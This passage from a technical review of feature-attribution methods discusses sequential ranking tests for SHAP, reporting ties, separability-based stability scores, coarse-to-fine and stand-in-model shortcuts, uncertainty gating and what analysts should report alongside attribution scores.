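Repeating the test as samples are added, and stopping once it succeeds, raises the chance of a false result because each check is another opportunity for error. If two features are exactly tied, one test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of wrongly ranking one above the other. With five equally spaced checks, the chance is about 14 percent.

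Goldwasser and Hooker offer two methods for this problem. SPRT-SHAP, which uses KernelSHAP, computes how much more likely the data are if one feature truly ranks above another than if the two are tied, and stops when this likelihood ratio passes a fixed limit. For two features and typical settings, the estimated gap must reach about 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.96. With enough checks, the estimated gap between two tied features will cross any fixed threshold, so the test needs its cap on total sampling, even though Goldwasser and Hooker describe it as valid after any number of checks. SPRT-SHAP gave results for the top-five set in all ten combinations of data set and error rate, but for the top-five order in only one.

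StableSHAP instead discards both features' samples after a failed comparison and draws new ones, using the formula above to choose how many, so it concentrates its sampling on doubtful comparisons. In one census example, marital status clearly ranked first and kept its initial 100 samples. Repeated tests still raise the chance of a false result, even with new data. Two independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 9.75 percent chance of at least one. In the experiments, StableSHAP's error rates reached but didn't exceed the permitted 10 and 20 percent. StableSHAP also samples each feature separately, which takes about twice as many model calls as sampling whole orders.

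### When to report a tie

Neither algorithm reports ties. Both return "Failed to verify" if they run out of calls. To report a tie, an analyst has to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter.

Take B and C again, and suppose that differences under half a point don't matter. The analyst plans at most five checks and allows a 1 percent chance of error at each, which keeps the total chance below 5 percent. The interval at each check extends 2.58 standard errors on either side of the estimated gap.

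| Orders so far | Estimated lead of B over C | Standard error of the lead | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.79 to 1.39 | Continue |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.45 to 0.65 | Continue |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.26 to 0.46 | Report a tie |

At 900 orders, every plausible difference between B and C is smaller than half a point, so the analyst can stop. A's lead of 4 over B is clear at the first check, where its interval runs from 2.91 to 5.09. If the calls had run out after 400 orders, the analyst should have reported B and C as "undecided". Calling every non-significant gap a tie would let an analyst produce ties by sampling too little, because with few enough orders almost no gap is significant.

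### Measuring how far apart the scores are

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run an explainer 50 times and compare the distributions of each feature's scores. The separability of two features is 1 minus the fraction of their combined area that the two distributions share, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among its top k features has a separability of at least 0.9. For bell-shaped distributions with equal standard deviations, a separability of 0.9 means the means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart, so a single run would reverse the pair about 3 percent of the time.

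This measure is useful for judging how much to trust one run. The average of 50 runs is about seven times more precise, so it may give a reliable order even when the measure shows that the order from a single run is unreliable.

The definition also has a gap, because it compares the top k features only with each other. In the four-feature example, if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, A and B are separable but B and C are not. k is then 2, even though C might belong in second place. Conti and colleagues' version for groups avoids this by comparing the features inside a group with those outside. For LIME on a customer-churn data set, the top six features formed a separable group in about 60 percent of cases and the top four in about 30 percent.

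With random forests on four tabular data sets, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for 74 to 100 percent of the predictions. On two of the data sets, the sample was so large that SHAP's scores hardly varied, so the result reflects the amount of sampling as well as the method.

### Grouping features and searching from coarse to fine

Dividing a 20-word sentence into five phrases cuts the number of coalitions from about a million to 32. *CafGa* (2025) lets users choose the groups. Ten participants made explanations with it, and four experts rated those explanations the most helpful in 64 percent of comparisons with two automatic methods. This result is encouraging, but four experts is a very small sample. Grouping also changes the scores being estimated, as merging the two income figures did in the loan model, so the analyst should choose groups that the reader will recognize as units.

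A coarse-to-fine search uses group scores only to choose which parts to score individually. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) first remove whole paragraphs, keep those with the highest scores, and then remove single sentences from those. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out takes 101 calls. Keeping two paragraphs takes 11 calls on nearly the whole text and 21 on a fifth of it, which is about as much computation as 15 calls on the full text. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

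Like ordinary occlusion, this search can fail when the text states a fact twice, because it may drop both copies. If it keeps only one, that copy looks essential, although its leave-one-out score in the full text is near zero.

Liu and colleagues also reduce computation without changing the scores. Deleting a sentence doesn't affect a language model's computation on the text before it, so they store and reuse those results. In theory this halves the computation, but the measured speedup was about 1.6 times.

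### Using a smaller model as a stand-in

A small model can approximate a large model's scores. Liu and colleagues measured how deleting each sentence changed the probability that smaller Llama models assigned to the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting scores had a correlation with the large model's scores of 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

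It is safer to use the small model to shortlist passages and the large model to score them. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten passages included 85 percent of the passages that scored exceptionally high with the large model. *Focus-LIME* (2026) applies the same idea to LIME. Combining small stand-in models with the other shortcuts made AttriBoT more than 300 times faster than ordinary leave-one-out.

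Stand-ins are less reliable when the models are less closely related. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models on yes-or-no questions about a passage. For a typical pair, one model's outputs explained 72 percent of the variation in the other's. Its leave-one-out scores explained 45 percent when sentences were removed and 17 percent when single words were removed. Noise between repeated runs was too small to account for the difference. Squaring Liu and colleagues' correlations gives 88 and 77 percent, though on a different task.

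A stand-in can work better on some prompts than its average suggests. Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time on the third of prompts where one passage most strongly supported the answer, but only 47 percent on the rest. Chlenski and colleagues advise measuring agreement on attributions directly, because agreement on answers can overstate it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) likewise found that stand-ins that reproduced more of an AI agent's actions weren't consistently better at identifying the sources that led to those actions. However, it tested the stand-ins against sources that annotators had marked, and the agent may have relied on others.

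### Skipping uncertain predictions

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, save calls by not explaining some predictions. They measure epistemic uncertainty, which arises when a model has seen too little relevant training data, and defer the explanations of the most uncertain predictions. If estimating uncertainty takes m model runs, an explanation takes d runs, and the analyst defers a share ν of the inputs, the total cost relative to explaining everything is

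m/d + (1 − ν)

If estimating a neural network's uncertainty takes 50 runs per input and a LIME explanation takes 5,000, deferring half the inputs takes 51 percent as much computation as explaining them all. A random forest's uncertainty takes almost no extra computation, because it is the disagreement among trees that have already made their predictions.

The team tested the idea with SHAP on random forests. They added noise to the inputs and counted an explanation as stable if its feature ranking stayed similar. The first column below is derived from their published precision and recall.

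| Data set | Stable among all explanations | Stable after deferring half | Share of stable explanations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% | 57% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

On the beans and rice datasets, gating removed nearly all the unstable explanations, but also about four in ten of the stable ones. It helped much less on the wine dataset, where uncertainty varied little between inputs. With LIME and a neural network, the remaining wine explanations were slightly less stable than the full set.

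These tests measure robustness to small changes in the input. The SHAP routine for trees doesn't sample coalitions, so extra model calls wouldn't have made its rankings steadier. This casts doubt on Mikriukov and colleagues' other proposal, to send uncertain predictions to an explanation method that uses more computation. *Selective Explanations* addresses a more fixable problem by predicting where a trained explainer is wrong. Deferral is also unsuitable if everyone is entitled to an explanation, and a borrower may have the most reason to ask for one when the model has little evidence about their case.

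### Precise scores for the wrong quantity

Intervals, ranking tests and separability scores cannot detect a poor removal method. For example, the black pixels that wrongly scored zero on the handwritten digits would get zero-width intervals.

The same applies to the choice of value function. In the earlier example with two identical features, the feature the model doesn't use could score 0 ± 0.01 with background fillings and 0.25 ± 0.01 with conditional ones, and neither interval would show that the two value functions disagree. In an extreme case that Conti and colleagues acknowledge, an explainer that returns arbitrary but distinct constants gets a perfect stability score.

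### What to report with the scores

Current recommendations focus on stating what an attribution score measures. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions, built around five choices. Three apply directly to removal-based methods: the value function, the reference that replaces missing features, and the distribution of masked inputs. The other two, the path and the conservation rule, matter mainly for gradient-based methods.

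Explanations of language models need more detail because each word a model writes becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, asks analysts to state the score and output they are explaining, what they hold fixed, how the model generates the output, and which features can receive credit. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt can, most goes to "black". In a test on 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the credit and the question received 25 percent. Someone who read those scores as a measure of the prompt's influence would underestimate it. Nguyen used a gradient-based method, but an analyst who deletes words must also choose which words can receive credit.

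An analyst should also report the number of model calls, the random seeds, the intervals for any gaps that matter, and whether unresolved features are tied or undecided. Comparisons between methods need to control for how much text each method keeps. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method with higher scores overall keeps more words, so it can do better on the test without ranking the words any better. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.
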